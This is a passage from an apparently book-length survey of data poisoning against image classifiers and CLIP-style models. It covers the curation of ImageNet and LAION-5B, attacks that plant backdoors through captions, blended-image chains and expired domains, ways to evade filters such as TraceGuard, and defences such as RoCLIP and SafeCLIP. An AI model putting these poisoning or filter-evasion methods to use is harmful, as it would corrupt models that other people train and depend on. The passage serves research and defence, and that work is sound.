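| Attack | Inspecting the pictures | Comparing labels with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | Shows the pasted trigger | Shows the wrong labels |
| Label-consistent | May show the trigger, if it isn't too faint | Shows nothing wrong |
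| Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent | May show faint noise, but no trigger | Shows nothing wrong |
| FLIP | Shows nothing, because the pictures are clean | Shows the wrong labels |

Comparing labels with images works against FLIP only if the check is thorough. Someone who rechecked 500 random CIFAR-10 images after an attack with 1,000 flips would find about ten wrong labels on average, and could easily blame careless annotators. Correcting those ten would leave about 990 in place. If a corrupted teacher produces soft labels that each give 80% of their weight to the true class, the check might find nothing, because the class with the most weight is always correct.

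Attacks that hide the trigger still get past both checks. Souri and colleagues cite evidence that people are good at spotting altered training images, so they also tested their attack with the change to each pixel limited to 8 steps instead of 16. Its success on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 37%. Human inspection may be unreliable, though, since the professional annotators in an experiment cited in the *SAGE* paper missed most poisons of this kind.

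## From ImageNet to LAION-5B: how people stopped checking training data

Attackers hide their triggers and keep their labels correct in case somebody checks the training data. Paid workers checked every picture in ImageNet, the photograph collection that researchers used to test many of these attacks. LAION-5B, released in 2022, is about 400 times as large, and software alone selected its pictures. Developers used it to help train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

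### Several votes for every picture

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) started *ImageNet* to illustrate WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and has about 80,000 noun groups. They wanted 500 to 1,000 pictures for each group, such as "whippet" or "Burmese cat".

Deng and colleagues first queried several image search engines with every synonym for each category. To get more results, they added a broader word (as in "whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average, most of them wrong. They put the accuracy of image search at about 10%. In the talk *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, project leader Li (2010) put it at 26% for mammals.

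Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a batch of candidates with the category's definition and clicked on the pictures that showed the object. Some workers didn't read the definitions, so the team added a quiz. Because workers also disagreed, the team collected several votes per picture, and more for difficult categories. At least ten workers voted on a sample from each category, and the team used their votes to estimate the chance that a picture was correct for each combination of votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. For the remaining pictures, the team kept collecting votes until the confidence was high enough.

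By 2009, ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, or about 600 per category. Roughly 94% of the candidate images had been rejected. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) reports that 49,000 workers from 167 countries contributed between 2007 and 2010. The collection reached 14.2 million pictures by 2014, but most researchers train on a subset with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

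This procedure gave an attacker little control over labels. Anyone could put a picture on the web and hope that a search engine would find it, but the label came from the search query, and a worker could only accept or reject it. To get a dog into the cat category, the attacker needed a search engine to return the dog for "cat" and several workers to agree that it was a cat. A clean-label poison would have been much easier to get in, because Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept pictures even if the scene was cluttered or the object was partly hidden.

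### How many labels were still wrong

Estimates of ImageNet's remaining errors differ by a factor of about 40:

| Who checked | What they checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | 1,500 test images | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 2021 | 5,440 suspicious images out of 50,000 in the validation set | at least 5.8% |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | All 50,000 validation images | about 12% |

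The dataset's creators reported the lowest error rate. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 pictures and found five mistakes, which matched the 99.7% accuracy that Deng and colleagues had measured in 2009.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a trained network to look for wrong labels in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The network flagged 5,440 images for which another class seemed more likely. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one and chose the original label, the network's suggestion, both or neither. A label counted as wrong unless at least three of the five chose it alone, and 2,916 labels were wrong by this standard. Most workers chose the network's suggestion in 1,428 of those cases, both labels in 597 and neither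 in 293. No answer won a majority in the other 598. The true number of errors is probably higher, because nobody rechecked the 44,560 images that the network didn't flag.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, mark every immediately noticeable object in the whole ImageNet validation set. In 8.3% of the pictures, the original label was not among the classes the annotators found, and another 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures showed objects from more than one class.

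Part of the gap comes from the question workers were asked. A worker shown a sidewinder and asked whether it is a Saharan horned viper will probably say yes, because the two snakes look almost identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues traced one such photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah to identify the snake. They also rewrote some class definitions as they went, so some of their corrections come from the new definitions.

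Human checking therefore raised the share of correctly labeled pictures from at most about a quarter to roughly nine in ten. That was good enough for training, but a small attack could still go unnoticed among the mistakes. Nobody has established that the training set has the same error rate Northcutt and colleagues found in the validation set, but if it does, it contains about 75,000 wrong labels.

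### Pictures and captions from the web

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learns from pictures and their captions instead of class labels. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for text. Training gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings, so the model can classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly this way, without training on ImageNet's labels. The previous best under that condition was 11.5%.

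OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the internet. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched any of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query. It published the model but not the data.

LAION, a non-profit network of researchers and volunteers, built public replacements. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe the first, and Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the second. Both datasets started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and went through much the same steps:

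1. Software went through the archive for images with alt-text, which is the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the image.
2. It downloaded the images and dropped any with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. It also removed duplicates, which for LAION-400M meant entries with the same address and text.
3. CLIP computed one embedding for the image and one for the text, and the software kept the pair only if the cosine of the angle between them was at least a threshold $\tau$.
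4. The software used the embeddings again to filter out illegal content. For LAION-5B, it also scored each image for sexual content and watermarks. The team left most offensive images in the dataset with a tag, so that users could decide what to exclude.

The threshold $\tau$ was 0.3 for LAION-400M, which ended up with 413 million pairs. For LAION-5B, it was 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else, and the similarity test cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English text, 2.26 billion have text in other languages, and 1.27 billion have text that the software could not assign to a language.

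People checked the filter rather than the dataset. The LAION-400M team chose the filter's threshold by looking at examples, and the LAION-5B team inspected samples of the results. According to the LAION-5B documentation, no crowdworkers took part.

Models trained on unchecked data performed well enough that few users had a reason to miss the checks. CLIP's largest design, when trained by the LAION team on LAION-400M, classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's own version. Training on the English part of LAION-5B raised this to 75.2%.

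### What it would cost to look

Li's 2010 talk contains an estimate of the work that ImageNet needed. With 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people to check every picture and a speed of two pictures a second, the job takes 600 million seconds, or 19 years without a break. The same speed and number of checkers give, for five billion images,

$$\frac{5 \times 10^9 \times 3}{2} = 7.5 \times 10^9 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.1 \text{ million hours}$$

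That is a year's work for about 1,000 full-time employees. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, it would cost $21 million, which a large company could afford but a volunteer project could not. This estimate is too low, because half a second is enough to see whether a picture shows a dog but not to read a caption and compare it with the picture. At five seconds per pair, the total is 21 million hours, and that covers only the pairs that passed the filter. Software is far cheaper. The version of CLIP that LAION used can process 1,800 images a second on one GPU, or all 50 billion candidates in about 320 days.

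Text is even less practical for people to check. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a language model with 500 billion parameters should train on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need around 60,000 years to read them all.

Developers also had less reason to pay for labels once models could learn from captions and raw text. Carlini and colleagues explain that the field accepted lower-quality data to get more of it because neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise, and noisy data can even make them more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of input. Tolerating random noise doesn't protect them from errors that an attacker chooses.

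### A list of links

LAION doesn't distribute any pictures. Each entry in LAION-5B lists an image's web address, accompanying text, size, similarity score, and scores for sexual content and watermarks. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures, which takes about a week on ten machines with LAION's software.

LAION distributes links instead of pictures partly because of copyright, since it owns the list but not the images or the text. Carlini and colleagues also cite privacy and the cost of storing the pictures, which take up several hundred terabytes. ImageNet doesn't own its pictures either and describes itself as a list of web images, but researchers who accept its terms for non-commercial use can get the pictures through its site.

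LAION-5B is a list of links, so once a website deletes a photograph, nobody can download it through LAION-5B any more, which benefits the people pictured. But CLIP scored only what was at each address on the day of the crawl, and LAION can't guarantee that a link still leads to the same image, or to any image at all. An attacker can take over an expired web address and put a different image there.

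### What nobody had seen

LAION warned users in its announcement that LAION-5B was "uncurated", and the 2022 paper advised against using the dataset for anything but research. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained images of child sexual abuse. The observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, mentions hundreds of known images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) puts the number at more than 1,000 and notes that the researchers had examined only a subset of the files.

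They found the images by hashing, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint that software can compare with the fingerprints of known images. David Thiel, the report's lead author, told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such material unless they had taken "extraordinary measures to stop it". The observatory called on people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned (Fortune, 2023).

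LAION answered that its datasets contain only links, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. In August 2024, it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), with the help of the observatory and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They supplied lists of known links and fingerprints, and LAION removed 2,236 matching links (The Decoder, *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*), or about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset.

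These images show how little anyone knew about the dataset's contents, though they are not an example of poisoning, because nobody is known to have planted them to corrupt a model. Possessing such material is a crime, LAION had specifically tried to filter it out, and child-protection groups already kept lists of fingerprints for it, yet some of it stayed in a public dataset for more than 20 months. Poisoned images would be harder to find, because no organisation has fingerprints for pictures an attacker has just made.

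### Software as the curator

The software rejected about 90% of the candidates for LAION-5B, not much less than ImageNet's workers did, so "uncurated" is misleading if it suggests that everything got in. Much as ImageNet's workers did, the software checked whether each picture matched the words attached to it. A photograph of a dog with the caption "cat" would probably get a low score.

An attacker is nevertheless in a much better position with LAION-5B than with ImageNet. An attacker could supply a picture to ImageNet, but the label came from a dictionary and strangers voted on whether it fit. With LAION-5B, an attacker who owns a website can supply both the picture and its alt-text. The attacker can also test the pair before posting it, because OpenAI published the CLIP model that LAION used and LAION published its thresholds. If the pair scores too low, the attacker can adjust the picture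 or the text until it passes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang had beaten outlier filters in much the same way. It is harder to test an attack against human voters in advance, although people miss faint changes that software might catch.

Attackers have less reason to use clean labels when nobody checks the data. Carlini and colleagues point out that early attackers tried to fool human annotators because their victims used curated datasets, and that attackers targeting uncurated data don't need to. A poison's caption now has to pass an automated check, but it may not have to look right to a person.

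LAION's other rules give limited protection. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from repeating one entry thousands of times. But LAION-400M's duplicate check compared addresses and text, so the same picture at two addresses counted as two, and according to its documentation, LAION-5B still contains near-duplicates. Volunteers also ran some of the crawling and scoring on their own computers, so the project had to trust them too.

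Later pipelines select data more carefully, but mostly to make models more accurate. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, compare LAION's method with two others that developers use for images:

- DataComp is a competition between filters. Every team starts from the same 12.8 billion pairs, picks a subset, and trains the same model on it. The organisers then score the model on dozens of tasks. One standard filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) notes that DataComp also discards pairs that its classifiers identify as toxic or sexual. A filter that let poison through would lose nothing in the competition unless the poison lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, and targeted attacks and backdoors barely do.
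- DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures alone, uses trusted collections such as ImageNet as a guide. Software removes near-duplicates from 1.2 billion web images, then looks for pictures whose features resemble those in the trusted collections. This produced a training set of 142 million. The votes of ImageNet's workers still influence what gets in, but only at a distance. An attacker who knew the feature extractor could try to give a poison the features of an ImageNet picture, as in *Poison Frogs*.

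Language model developers filter web text in a similar way, using classifiers to score pages for quality and programs to delete repeated passages. They also buy licences to news archives and other collections. With a licence, they at least know who supplied the data, though not necessarily whether the supplier checked every item.

Synthetic data moves the problem to the model that generates it. Google had already used synthetic captions when it trained BASIC, an image-text model, on 6.6 billion pairs. For 5 billion of them, it replaced the original text with a list of classes from its own labelled dataset. An outsider can't write these captions directly, but anyone who corrupts the model that produces the labels can influence all of them. FLIP's poisoned teacher passed on a backdoor through its labels.

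People still check data by hand when the dataset is small and its labels are used to compare models. Volkov and colleagues checked ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that annotators and models working together did better than either alone. In an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted its answer about half the time. Nobody has done the same for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images or for datasets with billions of images.

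Some researchers are now building filters to catch deliberate poisoning. Gupta and Passerone's detector is an ordinary classifier, such as a support vector machine, trained to separate clean pictures from poisoned ones using features computed by an existing model, ImageBind. They tested it on 176,200 images and three attacks. The detector learns from examples of poisoned pictures, so the defender has to know what an attack looks like first, and handling new attacks means adding new detectors.

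## Poisoning models that learn from captions and unlabelled images

Models such as CLIP learn from captions instead of labels, and whoever posts a picture on the web can write its caption. Semi-supervised learning uses mostly unlabelled pictures, and the model predicts their labels as it trains. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini of Google published attacks on both kinds of training.

### How contrastive training uses captions

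CLIP's two networks learn their embeddings of pictures and text through contrastive training, which takes a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions and computes the similarity $s_{jk}$ between every picture $j$ and every caption $k$, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It then adjusts both networks to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

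The first fraction compares picture $j$'s similarity to its own caption with its similarity to all the captions in the batch. The second does the same for caption $j$ and all the pictures. The number $\tau$, which the model also learns, controls how much small differences in similarity matter.

Suppose a batch has three pairs, $\tau$ is 0.1, and a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the other two captions. The first fraction is then 0.79. If training raises the similarity to the picture's own caption to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.96 and the loss falls. Training therefore makes matching pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

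The finished model can classify pictures by comparing them with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat". This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled examples of the classes.

### Three images in three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added copies of a chosen photograph to the training set, each with a different caption about basketball, so that the model would classify the photograph as a basketball. They did not need to optimise its pixels. They found the captions by searching the dataset for the word "basketball", or made them from the 80 templates that CLIP's developers wrote for zero-shot classification.

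The captions have to vary because training can reduce the loss on a mismatched pair either by moving the photograph's embedding towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's embedding towards the photograph's. When one photograph is paired with many different captions, it is simpler to move the photograph's embedding than to move all the captions' embeddings.

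Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. Three poisoned examples, or 0.0001% of the data, made the models assign the target image to the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 ImageNet classes, 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned examples in a set of 15 million pictures, the attack succeeded 20% of the time.

For a backdoor, they pasted a small checkered patch on many different pictures and gave those pictures captions describing the target class. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of Conceptual Captions, the backdoor worked 50% of the time. The patch covered less than 1% of a picture, but it raised the average similarity between two unrelated pictures from about 0.1 to 0.78. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean pictures. Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never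 worked on a model with one million parameters but worked consistently on one with 30 million.

Carlini and Terzis compare these figures with the 1% or so needed by attacks on supervised classifiers that kept their labels correct, which is 100 to 10,000 times as much. When Turner and colleagues used wrong labels against a supervised classifier, 75 images out of 50,000 were enough for a backdoor. That is 0.15% of the data, 15 times the share that Carlini and Terzis needed but only a quarter as many images. Much of the gap therefore comes from keeping labels correct, which an attacker doesn't have to do when nobody reads the captions. Contrastive training is harder to attack in one respect. A wrong label directly trains a supervised classifier to give the wrong answer, while a wrong caption only moves an embedding, and the attacker has to hope that a later classifier misclassifies it.

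The attack also works on LAION-400M, a much larger dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained an open version of CLIP on their own copy after replacing 1,000 images for each target picture. To make the model label a picture "apple", for example, they chose 1,000 entries whose captions mentioned apples and replaced each image with the target picture. The model gave 60% of the targets the wrong label the researchers had chosen, although the poison for each was only about 0.00024% of the dataset.

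Attackers can target text too. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on a dataset that included 125 captions about sheep paired with pictures of aeroplanes, or 0.08% of the data. When they used the model to search for images, an aeroplane appeared in the top ten results for 94% of new captions about sheep, compared with 20% in their baseline.

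### What a matching filter catches

LAION's CLIP filter compared captions with pictures, so it could catch a wrong caption even if no person looked at it. Carlini and Terzis assumed only simpler cleaning, such as removing duplicate images, which an attacker can evade by adding a little noise to each copy. In the LAION-400M experiment, the original pictures had passed the filter, but their replacements never went through it.

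Yang, He and colleagues tested such a filter on their own attack. They used a clean CLIP model to calculate one minus the similarity between the image and caption in each pair. Most clean pairs scored near 0.75 and most poisoned ones near 0.85, so they deleted every pair above 0.80. After they trained a model on the remaining pairs, the highest-ranked aeroplane in a search for sheep came 49th on average, compared with 2nd without the filter. Ordinary searches worked as well as before.

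Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, ran a CLIP filter on 19 attacks. It usually removed 4–5% of the clean pairs, but the share of poison it removed varied enormously:

| Attack | How it works | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, one target | Pairs one picture with wrong captions | 100% |
| Carlini and Terzis, backdoor | Pairs patched pictures with wrong captions | 97% |
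| Text-Guided Backdoor | Combines a natural trigger word with slight changes to pictures | 9% |
| Concept-Guided Backdoor | Uses something already in the pictures as the trigger | 8% |
| Shadowcast | Links two concepts through plausible pairs | 0% |
| MP-Nav | Does the same with carefully selected concepts and pictures | 0% |

Obviously wrong captions are enough to poison a model only if nothing checks them against the images, or if the attacker can change the images after the check. Filtering therefore gives attackers a reason to return to plausible image-caption pairs.

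The filter also needs an unpoisoned matching model. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tried instead to filter using similarities computed by the model being trained, after one pass over the data. They set the threshold knowing which pairs were poisoned. When 0.005% of the data was poisoned, removing 75% of the poisons also removed 15.7% of the clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. When 0.1% was poisoned, removing 75% of the poisons also removed 98.3% of the clean pairs.

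*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that CLIP's similarity scores between images and captions drop significantly when software erases the writing inside the images. An attacker might therefore get a wrong caption past even an unpoisoned CLIP filter by writing the caption's words on the image.

### Spreading a wrong label without writing one

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few examples and adds a large number of unlabelled ones. The model first trains on the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the others and trains on those predictions. One such method, FixMatch, reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only a small part of the data labelled.

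An attacker can't choose any labels here, and simply adding the target picture to the unlabelled data achieves nothing, because the model will probably guess its class correctly. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, found a way to control the guess with a chain of blended pictures:

1. The attacker picks a target picture $x^*$ and a labelled training picture $x'$ from the class that the target should end up in.
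2. The attacker makes a series of blends, $x_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha\, x^*$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 (the labelled picture) to 1 (the target).
3. The attacker adds the blends to the unlabelled data, placing them up to three times as densely near $x'$ as near $x^*$.
4. The victim trains as usual. The model learns the label of $x'$ and gives it to the nearest blend, which looks almost the same. Once the model is confident about that blend, it trains on the guess and extends the label to the next one, and so on until it reaches the target.

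In one training run on CIFAR-10, the model learned the first picture in the chain after ten passes over the data, and the label reached the target after about 80. When Carlini put too few blends near the target, the label typically moved about 90% of the way along the chain and stopped.

Carlini tested FixMatch and two other recent methods on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (designed for semi-supervised learning), and on a set of house numbers from street photographs. The attack succeeded 67% of the time with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 pictures.

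More accurate training methods were easier to attack. With 0.2% poison, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against the three recent methods but rarely against four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy. Carlini suspects that the better methods learn more from the unlabelled data, including the poison. Extra labels protected some methods but not others. With 4,000 labels instead of 40, the attack's success against MixMatch fell from five trials in eight to one in eight, while against FixMatch it stayed at seven in eight.

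The basic attack requires knowing one of the labelled pictures. An attacker who knows none can start from another picture of the desired class and connect it to several more, which makes the model more likely to label the starting picture correctly. With 1% of the data poisoned, this worked in half of the trials.

These poisons have no labels when they enter the dataset, so they are neither clean-label nor dirty-label. The victim's own model assigns the wrong labels. Someone looking through the data might still notice the blends, which resemble double exposures, and throwing out strange pictures takes much less work than labelling everything. Carlini therefore also made the chain with a GAN, which generates a more natural-looking picture at each step. With 1% poison, this version succeeded in nine trials out of ten.

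Simple blends are easy for software to find, since any three from the same chain lie on a straight line in pixel space. A more general defence watches how the model's guesses change during training. Let $\mu_i$ list the changes in the model's prediction for picture $i$ from one pass to the next, over $K$ passes. Carlini compares these changes with the changes for picture $j$ one pass later:

$$\text{Influence}(i, j) = \bigl\lVert \mu_i^{(0,\,K-2)} - \mu_j^{(1,\,K-1)} \bigr\rVert^2$$

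A low value means that $j$ tends to follow $i$. Many other pictures influence an ordinary picture a little, but a blend mostly follows its neighbours in the chain. The value, averaged over each picture's five closest matches, was about 0.02 for clean pictures and below 0.0002 for every poison in a typical run. The defence separated poisons from clean pictures perfectly whenever the attack had worked, and when the attack had failed, it also flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures. The victim has to train twice, once to find the poisons and once without them. Carlini expects that later attacks will get around this defence.

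### Breaking the link between picture and caption

Developers can also defend CLIP during training, because they don't have to use the captions that came with the pictures. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's method, RoCLIP, keeps a changing pool of captions from the dataset. In every third pass over the data, it pairs each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the picture's own. A correctly captioned picture of a deer usually gets another caption about deer, while a deer captioned as a truck usually gets a caption about something other than trucks, which interrupts the false association.

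To test the RoCLIP defence, researchers poisoned a set of a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions by adding 16 target pictures, each with 50 wrong captions. The attack worked on 15 of the 16 targets without a defence and on two with RoCLIP. RoCLIP also cut the success rate of a backdoor from 78% to zero. Part of the protection came from random changes to the pictures and captions, which alone cut the targeted attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5% in a smaller test.

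Heavier poisoning requires more frequent swapping, which makes the model less accurate. The same researchers reported a loss of nearly ten percentage points when they introduced SafeCLIP, a replacement for RoCLIP, in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2023), which shares its main title with the 2021 paper on delusive adversaries. SafeCLIP tries to keep most of the poison out of contrastive training from the start:

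1. It trains the image network on pictures alone and the text network on captions alone for five passes. A cat with a caption about planes ends up near other cats, while its caption ends up near other captions about planes.
2. It runs one pass of ordinary contrastive training in very small steps, which begins to connect pictures with captions.
3. It puts the pairs with the highest similarity in a "safe" set and the rest in a "risky" set.
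4. It applies contrastive training only to the safe set, and keeps training on the risky pictures and captions separately. After each pass, it rechecks the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

On the million pairs, the safe set began with 11.4% of the data, and 0.000375% of it was poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the full set. SafeCLIP cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to zero, with no loss of accuracy on average. It also stopped label-consistent backdoors, which had succeeded 71% of the time. Its designers expect chains of blended pictures to be weak against it because every picture in CLIP's data needs a caption, and a blend close to the target with a caption from the wrong class is another mismatched pair.

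SafeCLIP did less well in later tests. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) reports that with 0.5% poison, SafeCLIP classes more than 70% of the clean data as harmful. SafeCLIP still trains on those pairs separately and may move them to the safe set later, so this error alone does not make the defence fail. But when Li and colleagues tested it on six attacks, performance on clean inputs fell by more than 50 percentage points in four of them, and in one the attack became more successful. This may be partly because most of their training sets had only 100,000 pairs, as SafeCLIP's designers found that it works better with more data.

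### Newer models and newer filters

Current vision-language models give text answers to questions about pictures, and developers often fine-tune them on small datasets. In Li and colleagues' tests, before any filtering, Shadowcast succeeded 97% of the time and MP-Nav 94%. *DPOison-VL* (2026) applies this kind of attack to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. It changes pixel values by at most 8 steps out of 255 and targets versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 with one to eight billion parameters. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) instead poisons the text that CLIP learns from.

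Some newer filters compare each pair with the rest of the dataset. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that backdoored pictures have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings. Their simplest score divides a picture's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour by the same distance for each of its neighbours, and averages the results. If the distance is 0.6 for the picture and 0.2 for all its neighbours, the score is 3, which marks the picture as an outlier. The approach can clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four GPUs. It also found a backdoor in the original dataset that apparently nobody had planted, and a popular open version of CLIP had learned it.

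Huang, Erfani and colleagues report that the detector is highly accurate against backdoors, but in Li and colleagues' tests it found only 5% of the patched pictures and 7% of the poison on average over the 19 attacks. The choice of model may partly explain the difference, because the detector was designed for embeddings from models that had already trained on the poison.

Li and colleagues' own filter, TraceGuard, looks for what poisons have in common, because a small number of them can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. One of its six measurements checks whether a picture's caption resembles the captions of the most similar pictures. Another looks for phrases that recur unusually often. TraceGuard then looks for picture-caption pairs that rank as suspicious in several ways, and uses the data to determine how many to delete.

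Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. After training on what remained, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Shadowcast's success rate fell from 97% to 0.2%, but accuracy on clean inputs also fell, from 90% to 72%. Deleting only the poisons had the same effect, so TraceGuard did not cause the drop in accuracy by deleting too many clean pairs.

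Removing most of the poison isn't always enough. TraceGuard found 91% of the *ToxicTextCLIP* poisons, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate test with every poison removed, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can also evade detection by varying the wording. Using two alternative phrasings in the Text-Guided Backdoor reduced the share of poison found from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 16%.

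TraceGuard also deletes 5–20% of a dataset that contains no poison. When Li and colleagues varied the amount of poison in an attack called BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed it at all four levels they tested below 5% of the data. Carlini and Terzis had planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of the data.

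## Getting poison into a web-scraped dataset: expired domains, Wikipedia edits and public uploads

Carlini and Terzis added the poison to the training set themselves, like almost everyone who had published an attack. An outsider has to get poison into the dataset without controlling what the developer collects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could do this reliably. They found two weaknesses, both related to timing. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes a picture after the dataset's maintainers have indexed it. In frontrunning, a snapshot captures the attacker's malicious edit before a moderator removes it.

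### Links that change owner

Anyone who trains on a list of links such as LAION-5B has to download the pictures again, and by then some of the domains may have new holders. A holder only rents a domain name, and when they stop paying, somebody else can rent it and put anything at the old addresses. Criminals had already exploited the expired domains of defunct banks in this way.

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, three that pair photographs of faces with names and seven that pair pictures with captions. They used two data centres to look up every domain in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how much of each dataset someone could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains.

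| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
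| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-5B, English | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-5B, other languages | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-5B, language unknown | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |

Older lists generally contain more expired domains, but a new list isn't safe either. COYO-700M came out during the study, and the researchers checked it the same day. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, so some domains had already expired, and for under $1,000 the researchers could have bought enough of them to control 0.1% of its images.

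Some attacks would have needed a much smaller budget. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images, and Carlini and Terzis had already planted a backdoor by poisoning the same percentage of a smaller dataset.

The new owner of an expired domain can't write captions as their attacker could, because the captions are in the published list, and has to find pictures whose captions already suit the attack. The LAION-400M experiment that made a model mislabel 60% of its targets worked under this restriction. In the same training run, the researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION had tagged as unsafe. Stable Diffusion's safety filter relies on a CLIP model, and with the poisoned one it would have blocked nine of the ten. The researchers did all of this on their own copy of the data.

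The result is a dirty-label attack in which the attacker writes no labels. A developer could probably catch a crude substitution by rerunning LAION's matching filter after downloading.

### Counting downloads without poisoning anyone

Expired domains are useful to an attacker only if people still download the images on the lists. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived over twelve months. They answered every image request with the standard "not found" error, so downloaders skipped the entry as they would any dead link. A notice on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner.

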